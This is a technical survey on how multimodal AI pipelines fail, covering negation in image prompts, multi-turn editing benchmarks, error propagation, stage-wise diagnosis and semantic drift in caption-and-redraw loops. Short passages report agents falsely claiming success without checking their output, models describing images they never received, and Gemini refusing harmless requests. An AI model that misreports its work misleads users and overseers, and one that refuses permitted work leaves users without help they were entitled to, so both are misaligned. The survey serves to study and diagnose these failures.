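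All three open-weights models responded more to exclusions worded as an opposite, such as "dirty" in place of "clean", than to those worded with "no" or "not". FLUX.2 scored 0.058 on opposites and 0.027 on "no" and "not", where 1 would be perfect. A language model that rewrites "not lit" as "dark" may therefore help a little.

These experiments compare prompts that say "with a lamp" and "without a lamp". Testing whether *naming* the lamp makes it appear in the picture would also require a prompt that never mentions lamps. *NegT2IBench* doesn't include such a prompt either, but its results for color provide indirect evidence. Success fell from 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup".

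Because the benchmark uses ten colors, a generator that ignored "non-red" would draw cups in various colors and should pass most of the time, unless the forbidden color is the usual one for the object. The pass rate of 31.3% suggests that naming the color made the generator more likely to use it. The scoring may exaggerate this effect somewhat, because a picture also fails if the forbidden color is nearly tied for the best match. Across all categories, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden in 41.5% of the failed statements.

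An orchestrator can keep the name of an unwanted object out of the main prompt by describing only what should be on the desk, or by using a separate field for unwanted content if the generator has one. Either way, the orchestrator itself has to store the exclusion and reapply it on every later turn.

### The Gemini pictures of February 2024

In early February 2024, Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people. Users soon showed that it would depict German soldiers of the Second World War as racially diverse, and Google switched the feature off within three weeks.

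Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He confirmed that the feature used the image generator Imagen 2 and that Google had tuned it to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff "we got it wrong".

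Raghavan didn't mention prompt rewriting; that claim came from outside the company. PhoneArena's *Google’s Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time* cited a post on X claiming that Gemini inserted terms such as "South Asian" into prompts before the image model received them. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* presented the rewriting as fact, while an article from the Australian Academy of the Humanities said that nobody outside Google knew for certain but that the pictures were a strong hint.

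Rewriting is a plausible explanation, since OpenAI had described doing much the same with DALL-E 3. But "tuned" could also refer to training the language model or Imagen 2, and the pictures alone don't show which it was.

In this episode, a general rule about showing varied people probably overrode information that the system had and passed on, rather than the system simply losing context. The requests named a historical setting, and the pictures were recognizable as German soldiers of that war, so the setting must have reached the generator in some form.

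### How benchmarks test longer sessions

Later systems usually edit the previous picture instead of drawing a new one from text. The generator then receives the picture of the desk as input, but each edit may still lose some of the desk's details.

To measure this, a benchmark has to separate changes the user requested from changes nobody wanted. *MTEdit* (2026) gives a judge model the original picture, the current picture and every edit instruction so far. The judge scores from 0 to 10 how well the untouched content has survived:

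- who or what the subject is, how many there are, and their pose
- the layout, the camera framing and the background
- attributes that no instruction mentioned

A model judging a series of image edits needs all the instructions, because otherwise a mug made blue by the second instruction would look like an error after the fifth. *AnchorEdit* (2026) has GPT-4o compare each picture with both the original and the one just before it. Comparing only with the previous picture could miss a face that changes slightly each time and ends up looking like someone else's.

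Most existing benchmarks are too short to show much of this loss. *ACEdit* (2026) notes that EdiVal has three edits per session, MagicBrush at most three and MSE-Bench five. Omni IIE Bench has sessions of up to 16 turns, but they average 4.35 and only 9 of 260 reach ten. Length matters because small losses compound. If each edit independently had a 95% chance of preserving a detail, the detail would survive three edits 86% of the time and ten edits only 60% of the time.

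*ACEdit* therefore extends EdiVal to ten turns. It measures how much the unedited objects and the background differ from the source picture. It also checks whether the model carried out the edits, because a model that did nothing would score very well on preservation. Most of the scores describe the tenth picture, so they show how much damage has built up by then but not on which turn it happened.

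*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) followed ten-turn sessions on three base models. With all three, the images developed speckles of color and broken texture and lost contrast over successive turns, but the main kind of damage and the turn on which it appeared differed between models. The sessions were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such damage occurs.

### Whether sending more history helps

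*Talk2Image* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that keeps a structured record of the conversation. On each turn, a language model combines the new message with all earlier messages and replies into one description of the desired scene. The system then sorts this description into subjects, attributes, background and excluded elements, and lists the exclusions separately. In the desk example, "lamp" would stay on that list until the user asked for one.

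The researchers ran the system on MagicBrush, then removed one part at a time. DINO here measures how similar pictures are, and the human ratings go up to 1.

| System | DINO similarity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.6177 | 0.7232 |
| MagicBrush (editing model) | 0.8273 | 0.7864 |
| GenArtist | 0.8492 | 0.7985 |
| Talk2Image | 0.8730 | 0.8264 |
| Talk2Image without the conversation record | 0.8542 | 0.7968 |
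| Talk2Image without specialized agents | 0.8356 | 0.7862 |
| Talk2Image without feedback | 0.8412 | 0.8031 |

Removing Talk2Image's conversation record lowered its human rating by about 0.03, to roughly the level of GenArtist, an earlier system that also used a language model to direct other tools. Removing the specialized agents, which find the part of the picture that needs to change and edit only that part, lowered performance more. In one example, when the user asked to move a monitor to the left side of a desk, systems that rewrote the prompt and redrew the whole picture also changed the rest of the layout, while Talk2Image changed only the relevant region.

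A good record of the conversation seems to help, and restricting the edit helps at least as much. The evidence is modest, because the tables give no margins of error and the competing systems are old. The scores are also averages over sessions of at most three edits, so they don't show whether the record becomes more useful as a conversation gets longer. Removing the record also removed the sorting into subjects and exclusions, and the loss of either could explain the difference. Giving the system the same messages as plain text would separate the two effects.

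Passing the conversation along as plain text also has drawbacks. *FreqEdit* (2025) argues against combining all of a session's instructions into one prompt, because the model must then make every edit at once while keeping the subject the same. *NegT2IBench* offers some support from ordinary image generation. Its hardest prompts combine two positive and two negated statements, and no model got more than 8.4% of those pictures entirely right. *FreqEdit* also notes that users often choose among several candidates before they continue, and a list of instructions doesn't record which picture they chose.

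Sending the generator only the latest picture preserves the removal of the lamp, but it also passes on every earlier mistake. If the second edit blurs the oak grain, the third edit starts with blurred grain. Sending the original photograph as well gives the generator a clean copy of the grain, but the text then needs to say that the lamp should stay out.

### Missing information or ignored information

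When an image generator puts a mug on the wrong side of a laptop, the image doesn't show whether the generator never received the words "left of the laptop" or received them and didn't follow them. Passing the generator more of the conversation can help only if the words were missing.

The first step is to record the prompt the image generator received. *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (2025) examines how DALL-E 3 depicts dairy and pig farms. The researchers asked the model not to revise their prompts, but this didn't always work, so they also recorded the prompts it actually used. Without those records, they could have blamed the image generator for something a revision had added.

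If the words were missing, the experimenter can supply them and keep everything else the same, including the model and the seeds. Let $q_0$ be the share of pictures that meet the requirement without the information, and $q_1$ the share with it. The original failure rate then splits into two parts:

$$1 - q_0 = (q_1 - q_0) + (1 - q_1).$$

The part $q_1 - q_0$ is the share of all pictures that fail only because the information is missing, and $1 - q_1$ is the share of all pictures that still fail after the generator receives it. Suppose the mug stands on the left in 50 of 100 pictures when the prompt gives no position, and in 80 of 100 when it says "left of the laptop". Of the 50 original failures, context loss explains 30, and the other 20 need a better generator or a clearer prompt. (This assumes that adding the words doesn't make matters worse.)

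When a generator has received the relevant words, an experimenter can test whether it uses them by reversing their meaning. Changing "left" to "right" in a prompt should move a mug to the other side, and if it doesn't, the generator isn't using the word. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* uses paired prompts in this way. Its generators had the words "without a lamp" in the prompt, so a longer conversation history would not have helped them.

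An editing model can also fail to preserve a picture it has just received. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* compared its full method with a version that lacked the "identity branch". Both versions followed the same editing instructions, but without the branch a chef's appearance began to change on the first turn, and by the tenth he looked like a different person. The model was working directly from the original picture on the first turn, so missing history can't explain the change on that turn.

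These tests treat the generator as a single unit. If its text encoder doesn't clearly distinguish "left" from "right", the difference reaches the generator but not the part that draws the image. Researchers can detect this loss only by comparing the encoder's vectors, which is possible with open-weights models but not with a commercial service that returns only pictures.

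## How one component's error spreads, and how to find its source

*Error propagation* occurs when one component makes a mistake and later components treat it as correct input. For example, an image generator can follow its prompt perfectly and still draw the wrong desk because an earlier component put a mistake in the prompt. When components pass only text to each other, those after the one that describes the photograph cannot check the description against the photograph.

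### One misreading, followed to the final picture

Suppose the describer mistakes the red mug for a candle and outputs "A wooden desk with an open laptop, a red candle and a desk lamp." It may have given "mug" almost as high a probability as "candle", but the caption is worded as confidently as a correct one.

The language model now has a caption that mentions a candle and a user's request for "the red mug left of the laptop and no lamp". It might interpret the candle as the mug, and the error would end there. Or it might include both objects and write, "A wooden desk with an open laptop, a red candle, and a red mug to the left of the laptop. There is no lamp on the desk."

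The generator draws both objects. It will probably add a flame, since candles in pictures are usually lit, and it may dim the room to match. The language model then tells the user that it has moved the mug and removed the lamp. On the next turn, it writes a new prompt from a conversation that mentions the candle twice. By then one wrong noun has produced an extra object, a flame and evening light, and anyone who looks only at the picture could easily blame the generator.

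Passing on the describer's doubts wouldn't necessarily have helped. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a captioning system with three components. A visual detector lists words that might apply to a picture and gives each a score. A language model, which has no access to the picture, turns the words into 500 candidate captions, and a reranker picks the one that best fits the picture. For a picture with no blender in it, the detector listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model used the word anyway and the reranker chose that caption, so all three components were partly responsible for the error.

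### What the reliability product leaves out

For a chain of $n$ steps, let $p_i$ be the chance that step $i$ succeeds when every step before it has succeeded. The chance that the whole chain runs without a fault is

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, four steps will all succeed about 81% of the time, and ten steps about 60%. For all ten to succeed 95% of the time, each would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

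The formula is exact, but people usually fill it with each component's score from a separate test, which assumes that failures are independent. They may not be, because a dark, blurry photograph could cause both a describer and an editing model to fail, and the failures would then affect fewer requests. If four steps each fail 5% of the time, all four succeed between 80% of the time (if no two failures coincide) and 95% (if they always do). For ten steps, the range is 50% to 95%. Multiplying the separate scores gives a result near the bottom of both ranges, so it tends to underestimate the success rate when the same requests cause trouble at several steps.

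A faultless run and a satisfied user are also different things. Let $s$ be the share of faultless runs whose final output meets every requirement, and $u$ the share of faulty runs whose output meets them anyway. The reliability of the system is then

$$R = P\,s + (1-P)\,u.$$

A faulty run can succeed because a later component repairs the fault, as when the language model guesses that the supposed candle is really a mug, or because the fault concerns something the user doesn't care about. A faultless run can fail if every component works but the notebook gets lost between them. If each of four steps is right 95% of the time, every faultless run succeeds ($s = 1$) and 30% of faulty runs succeed ($u = 0.3$), the system gets 87% of requests right. When only 90% of faultless runs succeed ($s = 0.9$), it gets 79% right.

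In *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), experts judged 130 requests stage by stage. With GPT-3.5 as the orchestrator, they rated 78.5% of the plans and 84.3% of the model choices as rational. Multiplying these rates gives 66%, close to the 63.1% of requests that the system resolved. The small gap leaves very little room for mistakes by the models that carried out the plans, which surely made some, so some requests probably succeeded despite a poor plan. With the weaker Vicuna-13b as the orchestrator, the experts rated 58.4% of the plans as rational, but the system resolved only 15.6% of requests.

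### How an orchestrator fails

An orchestrator can introduce errors even if every model it calls works well.

| Failure | Example on the desk request |
|---|---|
| Wrong plan | It has the desk redrawn from the caption, although an editing model could have changed the photograph |
| Wrong tool | It calls a cropping tool to get rid of the lamp |
| Malformed argument | It leaves out the file name that the editing model requires |
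| Misread or ignored result | The describer answers that the mug is on the right, and the orchestrator carries on as if it were on the left |
| False report of success | It tells the user that the lamp is gone without having received the finished picture |

HuggingGPT could fail in several ways. GPT had to write its plan in a strict format that listed each task, the tasks it depended on, and placeholders for files that didn't exist yet. If GPT broke the format, the program could stop with an error. GPT chose each tool from a short list of the most downloaded models for that type of task, which weren't necessarily suitable. Shen and colleagues tested planning on 46 complex requests that experts had annotated. GPT-4 got 41% of the plans right when the tasks formed a sequence and 58% when they branched, compared with 18% and 21% for GPT-3.5. These scores cover only the types of task in the plan,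 not their arguments.

Other early systems had a language model write a short program whose lines called vision models. Gupta and Kembhavi built one called VisProg and inspected about 100 of its results for each kind of task (*Visual Programming*, 2022). On questions about a single picture, wrong programs were the leading cause of error, affecting 16% of samples. On statements about pairs of pictures, the model that answered visual questions was a bigger problem, and a better one could have raised performance by up to 24%. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) also inspected VisProg, but found very few wrong programs and traced most errors to the vision models. Better language models may explain the difference, although the two studies also used different samples.

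Recent agents also often fail because they misread pictures. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 258 tasks that required them to read pictures and choose from more than 500 tools. The best model completed fewer than half. In 53% of the failures, the agent followed a correct workflow but took the wrong information from a picture. Smaller models tended to fail at deciding what to do, and larger ones at reading the pictures. Models scored about 20 points lower when all the pictures arrived at the start than when they arrived over the course of the conversation.

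*AgentVista* (2026) similarly found that four models each failed most often by misidentifying something in a picture. The agents could often zoom in on the right region but still missed a blurry or subtle clue. In *EgoBench* (2026), which uses first-person video, misperception and faulty logic caused most failures, and badly formatted tool calls caused few.

Not every test fits this pattern. In *TOBench* (2026), wrong tool calls and wrong parameters remained the most widespread problem, and misread pictures dominated only once a model could reach the right tools. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) covers four sets of robot-control tasks. In the two sets that depended most on physical action, 36% and 45% of the errors came from agents that failed to call a needed tool. In the two that depended more on perception, 47% and 43% came from agents that ignored what a tool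 returned.

All these figures can mislead because they are shares of failures. If a better orchestrator stops making planning errors, misread pictures will make up a larger share of the remaining failures even if the model reads pictures just as well as before. The categories also differ between studies, and in *AgentVista* a language model assigned the labels.

*WidgetVA* (2026), a test with interactive charts, instead reports a failure as a share of all episodes. The agent took reasonable steps and brought the chart into roughly the right state but still gave a wrong answer in 3.8% of episodes for a GPT model, 13.5% for a Gemini model and 16.8% for a Qwen model. In one case, Qwen selected the correct region of a chart but reported only on the men, although the task was to compare men with women.

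### Reports about pictures that never arrived

Agents can falsely report success because they haven't looked at their output. In many image-editing tasks in *TOBench*, agents made a plausible edit, then either stopped without inspecting the result or checked only the file's metadata.

A model may also describe a picture it doesn't have. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models with no pictures attached. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90–100% of the time. Newer models may behave differently.

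A chain can therefore lose a file without producing an error message. If the orchestrator fails to attach the photograph, the describer may return a fluent caption of a different desk, and the language model and the generator will use it as if it described the desk in the photograph.

### Replacing one output with a correct one

The most direct way to locate a fault is to correct one component's output and rerun everything after it. In the desk example, a developer would change "candle" to "mug" in the caption, then rerun the language model and the image generator with the same seed.

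Nushi and colleagues paid workers to fix the output of individual components in their captioning system on 1,000 pictures. The workers corrected the detector's words, removed clumsy or implausible captions from the language model's list, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. Other workers judged the final captions.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
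| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to matter most, but correcting the reranker helped more. A person who corrects the reranker by choosing among ten captions can also avoid those that contain the detector's errors, so the reranker didn't necessarily make the most mistakes. The experiment shows which component would help most if repaired, which may not be the one where the errors began.

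A correct repair can make the result worse. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed the word, the language model, which gave a low probability to a bear in glasses, produced a caption about a person. Correcting only the words for activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%. So a component may still be at fault when repairing it doesn't help, because the next component may be unable to use the correct input. A developer has to correct both together to find out.

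Some faults lie in the design. The detector's vocabulary had only 1,000 words, and "guitar" wasn't one of them, so no correction could produce a good caption of a picture with a guitar in it.

Corrected outputs are expensive because people have to make them, and Nushi and colleagues spent $1,850 on correcting and judging the full set. In *ViperGPT*, Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) used a cheaper test on another system that writes programs. They replaced a component's output with one that carries no information, such as the whole picture in place of the object the component should have found, and reran the same program. The drop in accuracy shows how much the system depends on the component, but not how often the component is wrong, because replacing the output of a component that never errs can also lower accuracy.

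### Swapping one component

A developer can also replace one component with a better one without changing the rest. *A Stepwise Distillation Learning Strategy for Non-differentiable Visual Programming Frameworks* (2023) describes extra training for the vision models that VisProg and ViperGPT call. In 100 examples, VisProg's vision errors fell by 3 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 3. ViperGPT's vision errors fell by 7 points and its accuracy rose by 9; the other 2 points came from answers that had previously failed because of synonyms. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, vision errors on one task fell by 24 points and accuracy rose by 26.

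In these systems, when a vision error disappeared, the answer almost always became correct, unlike in the teddy bear example. This is probably because ordinary program code links many of the steps, and it passes on a correct value even if that value is unlikely. A chain that passes captions to a language model may behave more like the captioning system.

### Testing each stage: *Lost in the Grid*

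The third method is to test each stage separately and look for the one where performance breaks down. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, applied it to seven models that read pictures and produce text. The full task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto goals on a grid and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. Four stage tests asked a model to

- name the object in a marked cell
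- give the row and column of a marked cell
- predict the result of one move
- track the player's position over 5 to 20 moves

Every board came in two versions, a picture and an equivalent text grid. The *visual cost* is the accuracy with text minus the accuracy with pictures, which is how much accuracy a model loses by having to read the board from an image. The table gives results for four of the models, in percent, with the picture score first. In the interactive version of the task, the model makes up to three moves at a time and then receives the new board.

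| Test | GPT-6.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in a cell | 94.3 / 98.3 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 44.2 / 75.8 | 24.2 / 24.2 |
| Row and column | 89.7 / 99.2 | 97.0 / 100.0 | 23.3 / 83.3 | 11.2 / 24.6 |
| One move | 99.4 / 98.2 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 81.0 | 20.7 / 22.0 |
| Tracking | 87.9 / 86.7 | 100.0 / 99.2 | 43.1 / 60.4 | 0.8 / 2.5 |
| Full task, one answer | 61.8 / 66.2 | 82.2 / 80.0 | 1.3 / 8.9 | 0.9 / 0.0 |
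| Full task, interactive | 81.3 / 85.3 | 87.1 / 84.0 | 5.8 / 32.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The two proprietary models, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored above 86% on every stage test but still failed many levels. Giving them the board as text barely helped, so misreading the board doesn't explain the failures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models fail at planning, which comes after the tested stages. Of the 140 interactive attempts that these models failed, 131 ended with a push that made the level unsolvable. But the diagnosis relies partly on ruling out other causes, and these models took the one-move and tracking tests only on 6×6 and 8×8 boards, while the full task also included larger ones.

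Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's problem was instead that it often misread the picture, although it could apply the rules to a text board. 78% of its wrong predictions about a single move also gave the wrong starting position. To test whether misreading caused its errors, the researchers trained only its image-processing part and left the language model unchanged. The model's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 90.8% on rows and columns, and from 50.0% to 89.3% on single moves, although it had no training on moves. Its interactive success rate with pictures rose from 5.8% to 20.4%.

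Similar training taught Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to read positions perfectly, but its predictions of single moves didn't improve until it was also trained on the rules. It then predicted 84.3% of single moves correctly from pictures but still solved no levels, because it couldn't track a series of moves.

A failure late in the process can also hide an earlier one. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to solve a Sokoban level in one answer, it scored only 7.6 points lower with images than with text, because it rarely succeeded even with text. In an interactive maze game, where planning is easier, the gap was 37.7 points. Likewise, correcting a captioning model's errors may seem useless if the image generator fails on most of the prompts anyway.

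These are stages within single multimodal models, with no hand-offs between separately trained components, so the percentages don't apply to chains. The method does apply, and it is easier to use on a chain in that a developer can read and replace each stage's output. It is harder to use when that output is a caption, because no caption contains everything in a photograph, whereas a text grid can contain everything that matters about a Sokoban board. Replacing a caption with a better one may correct an error and add detail at the same time.

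### What logs can and cannot reveal

In a separate-model system, a developer can save every message passed between components. The developer can then compare the messages with the photograph, in order, to find the first false statement, in this case "a red candle". The developer can also check the log to see whether the orchestrator called the right tool and whether it attached the photograph. A single network that reads and draws without a hand-off leaves no readable record of what passed between the two steps.

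VisProg produced a page showing the input and output of every step. After reading these pages, Gupta and Kembhavi reworded instructions that had failed, for example by asking for the "most recent CEO of IBM" instead of the "CEO of IBM". Accuracy on image editing rose from 59.8% to 66.4% without any change to the models.

*OpenVLHarness* (2026) uses a model to read the logs. Given a failed attempt, the correct answer and the list of available tools, the model picks one main cause: the agent didn't call a tool, the tool's output was wrong, the output was in an unusable form, the agent ignored the output, the agent reasoned badly, or the question itself was faulty. A single label makes it easier to decide what to fix, but it wouldn't suit the imaginary blender example, where three components contributed to the error.

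Logs don't record why a component produced its output or whether it used everything it received, and a caption can be correct by luck. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks when they received no images, and that their written reasoning looked much the same with or without them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) also compares a model's answers with and without an image, and treats the output alone as insufficient evidence that the model used the image.

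A developer can do the same with a describer by repeating the call without the photograph. If the caption hardly changes, the describer probably wasn't using the photograph. The repeated call shouldn't mention that the picture is missing, because GPT-5.1 answered differently, and mostly worse, when instructed to guess. This test would catch a caption of an imaginary desk but not the error about the candle, because the describer did use that photograph and misread it.

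## How meaning drifts when models repeatedly describe and redraw

*Semantic drift* is the change in meaning that accumulates as models repeatedly convert content from text to image and back. If a system misidentifies a mug, the mistake affects only one picture when the chain runs once, but it can carry over into later pictures if the system describes the flawed picture and draws a new one from that description.

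Comparing the output with the input reveals a single bad conversion. Drift is harder to notice because each step can look reasonable. A red mug might become a reddish cup, then a brown cup, then a bowl. Drift also differs from deliberate variation, as when a user asks for three versions of a desk. Two pictures from the same prompt can differ in anything the prompt leaves open without any change in meaning.

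### What each step receives

A *text-first* chain draws a picture from a text, describes the picture, draws again from the description, and so on. An *image-first* chain starts by describing a picture. In both, each step receives only the latest output, so a text-first chain makes its second drawing from the first description, without the original text.

The data-processing inequality therefore applies at every step. If $X_0$ is the starting item and $X_n$ the output after $n$ conversions, then

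$$I(X_0;X_n) \le I(X_0;X_{n-1}) \le \dots \le I(X_0;X_1).$$

Once the notebook drops out of a caption, it can come back only by luck. The inequality doesn't say how quickly information disappears, and a system could in principle lose none. *Cyclic consistency* is the property that converting content to the other form and back recovers the original, and a perfectly consistent system would not drift at all. (Cycles can also keep the original in view. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), the describer compares each new picture with a target and asks for corrections.)

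### How quickly content disappears

Some tests, such as the one in *UniCorn* (2026), stop after a single cycle, so they can't show whether losses accumulate. Mollah and colleagues ran much longer chains on the seven systems they compared.

| System | Parameters | Picture width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 14 billion (7 billion active at once) | 1,024 |
| Janus Pro | 7 billion | 1,024 |
| VILA-U | 7 billion | 256 |
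| BLIP3-o | 4 billion | 1,024 |
| Janus | 1.3 billion | 1,024 |
| Show-o | 1.3 billion | 512 |
| LLaVA 1.5 + SDXL | 7 billion + 3.5 billion | 1,024 |

The chains started from 400 captioned pictures. Half came from NoCaps, which includes nearly 400 kinds of object missing from COCO, a common training dataset. The other half came from DOCCI, whose long captions cover positions, counts and written text.

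To measure drift, the researchers converted each output and the starting item into vectors and computed their similarity. Let $x_d$ be the starting item of chain $d$, $y_d^{(g)}$ its output at generation $g$, and $D$ the set of chains. The average similarity at generation $g$ and the score called Mean Cumulative Drift (MCD) are

$$S(g) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \mathrm{sim}\big(x_d, y_d^{(g)}\big), \qquad \mathrm{MCD} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} S(g).$$

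MCD is an average of similarities, so despite its name, a higher value means *less* drift. The researchers computed it for a starting text against later texts and against later pictures, did the same for a starting picture, and averaged the four results.

MCD is an average, so it can hide how similarity changes across generations. A system whose similarity falls from 0.9 through 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.3 has an MCD of 0.6, and so does one that stays at 0.6 throughout. The curves showing similarity at each generation are more informative. In comparisons of later texts with the original text, the best systems started at a similarity of about 0.65–0.70. BAGEL still scored around 0.65 at the end, while VILA-U fell below 0.40.

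Mollah and colleagues think BAGEL's size, design and training on mixed text and pictures probably explain its lead, but they didn't test these factors separately. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Show-o lost meaning more gradually than the Janus models, one of which is five times its size. VILA-U may be at a disadvantage because its pictures are only 256 pixels wide, which leaves little room for small objects. BAGEL and VILA-U both share weights, so this evidently doesn't prevent drift by itself.

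The other score, Multi-Generation GenEval (MGG), checks whether particular objects survive. The chains start from GenEval prompts in a longer, rewritten form, and an object detector inspects the later pictures. If $A_k(g)$ is the accuracy on task $k$ at generation $g$, then

$$\mathrm{MGG} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_k(g).$$

The six tasks include drawing pairs of objects and giving particular objects the right colors. Nearly every system could draw a single object at first, but for most systems, accuracy on position fell sharply after the first generation. Counts often failed because a caption dropped the number, replacing "three dogs" with "some dogs".

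The researchers illustrate six kinds of loss:

- position: a clock moves from the place that mattered in the scene
- identity: a poorly drawn baseball bat becomes a spoon
- style: a realistic picture turns into a cartoon, especially if it shows a rare combination such as a horse on a keyboard
- quantity: four clocks become a large number of clocks
- invented content: a city appears around an empty road
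- color: a brown bus turns yellow

LLaVA with SDXL, the only fully separate pair, did well on MGG but poorly on MCD. Mollah and colleagues conclude that it can render specific objects but doesn't preserve the whole scene. One of their examples suggests why. The photograph shows a cream-colored labradoodle from above, lying flat on dry grass among scattered leaves, with a red leash beneath it. LLaVA's caption describes a small white dog with a collar, relaxed and "possibly on a grassy field". SDXL can draw a dog from that caption, and the picture would pass an object test, but the caption omits the viewpoint, the leash and the leaves.

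However, the pair's good MGG score is an average that easier tasks must have raised. On prompts with two objects, the pair failed to draw both consistently after only a few generations. A single pair of models from 2023 is also too little evidence to tell whether separate training caused the poor MCD or whether better components would have avoided it.

People also ranked the systems without knowing which was which. Their rankings had correlations with MCD stronger than −0.80 (negative because the best rank is 1). For drawing, MGG matched the rankings more closely than ordinary GenEval, whose correlation was −0.75. But people judged only the first conversion, so their rankings are better evidence that the scores measure general quality than that they measure later drift. With only seven systems, the true correlation behind a measured −0.80 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.97.

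### Where a hundred cycles lead

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, ran SDXL and a version of LLaVA in a loop for 100 cycles per run. They used each of 100 starting texts at seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs. Temperature controls how often a language model picks less likely words. To vary the starting texts, a program kept replacing the least distinctive text with a more unusual one over 2,000 rounds.

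In one run, the starting text described a prime minister studying strategy documents as military action loomed. SDXL first drew what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later pictures showed people reading in a library. The library grew grander, then became a luxurious room, which finally turned red.

The texts moved away from their starting points quickly at every temperature, and their cosine distance from the start (1 minus the cosine similarity) leveled off at about 0.85 to 0.87. The distance between consecutive texts settled after about 20 cycles, at around 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones, so the pictures kept changing, but within a limited range.

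Hintze and colleagues then grouped the final texts by similarity and found 12 motifs, including lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. They call the result "visual elevator music". The number 12 is less certain than the convergence, because the grouping method produces however many clusters the researcher requests. They chose the number beyond which extra clusters helped little. The 100 final texts at a single temperature gave 14 to 20 clusters, more than the 12 from all 700. Some of the 12 are also broad, such as one that combines landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting.

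The describer's instructions may also have contributed. LLaVA had to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms" in 50 words or fewer, so it might well mention golden light and towering arches, which SDXL would then draw. A plain request to list the objects might lead to different images. The researchers explored longer descriptions, but found that they couldn't meaningfully compare distances between texts of very different lengths.

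The study also paired each of four image generators with each of four describers and ran each of the 16 pairs 40 times. The runs again ended in groups of similar pictures, though these groups varied slightly from pair to pair. The choice of describer explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed from step to step, and the choice of generator explained only 0.2%, so most of the variation was due to neither. This suggests that a developer who wants less drift should improve the describer first. But the study measured change in the texts, which the describer writes, so it may underestimate the generator's effect on the pictures.

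In some runs of 1,000 cycles, the picture from around the hundredth cycle seemed to persist, but the researchers didn't analyze these runs systematically. A Scimex press release, *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, reports that the pictures sometimes switched suddenly to a different generic motif several hundred cycles later.

The drift in Hintze and colleagues' study came entirely from passing text and pictures between models whose weights stayed fixed. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) presents the study as an early answer to what happens when AI trains on its own output, but the researchers didn't retrain any models.

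### Which combinations fall apart

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, used the same cycle to find out which objects a system readily puts together. They combined 150 everyday concepts into 11,175 pairs and tested 400 of the pairs on GPT-4o with DALL-E 3, the combination that ChatGPT had used. Each test had five rounds and ran three times. The measure of association between concepts $A$ and $B$ is the share of descriptions that still mention both:

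$$F(A,B) = \frac{1}{rn}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j=1}^{n} m_{ij},$$

where $r$ is the number of runs, $n$ the number of rounds, and $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the description in round $j$ of run $i$ mentions both concepts and 0 otherwise. A language model decided whether each description did.

At least one concept disappeared or changed at some point in 246 of the 400 pairs. Individual descriptions were more reliable than this suggests, because a pair counts as broken if just one of its 15 descriptions lacks a concept. If each description independently had a 94% chance of mentioning both concepts, about 60% of pairs would break. Some pairs may also have broken because the describer failed to mention an object that was in the picture. Single concepts failed in 26.4% of preliminary tests, so not every break reflects a weak association between two concepts.

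Surprisingly, a cow and a can of Coke stayed together, while a cow next to a doughnut tended to drift toward a pig. Neither similar names nor similar pictures predicted how well a pair of concepts would last, although excluding the pairs that never broke may have weakened these correlations. Combinations that placed concepts on a television screen were especially fragile, and 74% of them broke. Adding "cartoon style" to the request reduced this to 42.7%, probably because cartoons on television are familiar. If so, a developer can sometimes stabilize an unusual scene by adding a detail that makes it more ordinary, provided the user doesn't mind the detail.

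### Random errors or a pull toward common pictures

One explanation of drift is that small, unrelated errors add up. A describer misses a notebook, a generator moves a mug, and after enough cycles little of the desk remains. The other is that models fill gaps with whatever was common in their training, so that every cycle moves the picture a little closer to a familiar scene. The explanations make different predictions:

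| Measurement | Random errors | Pull toward common pictures |
|---|---|---|
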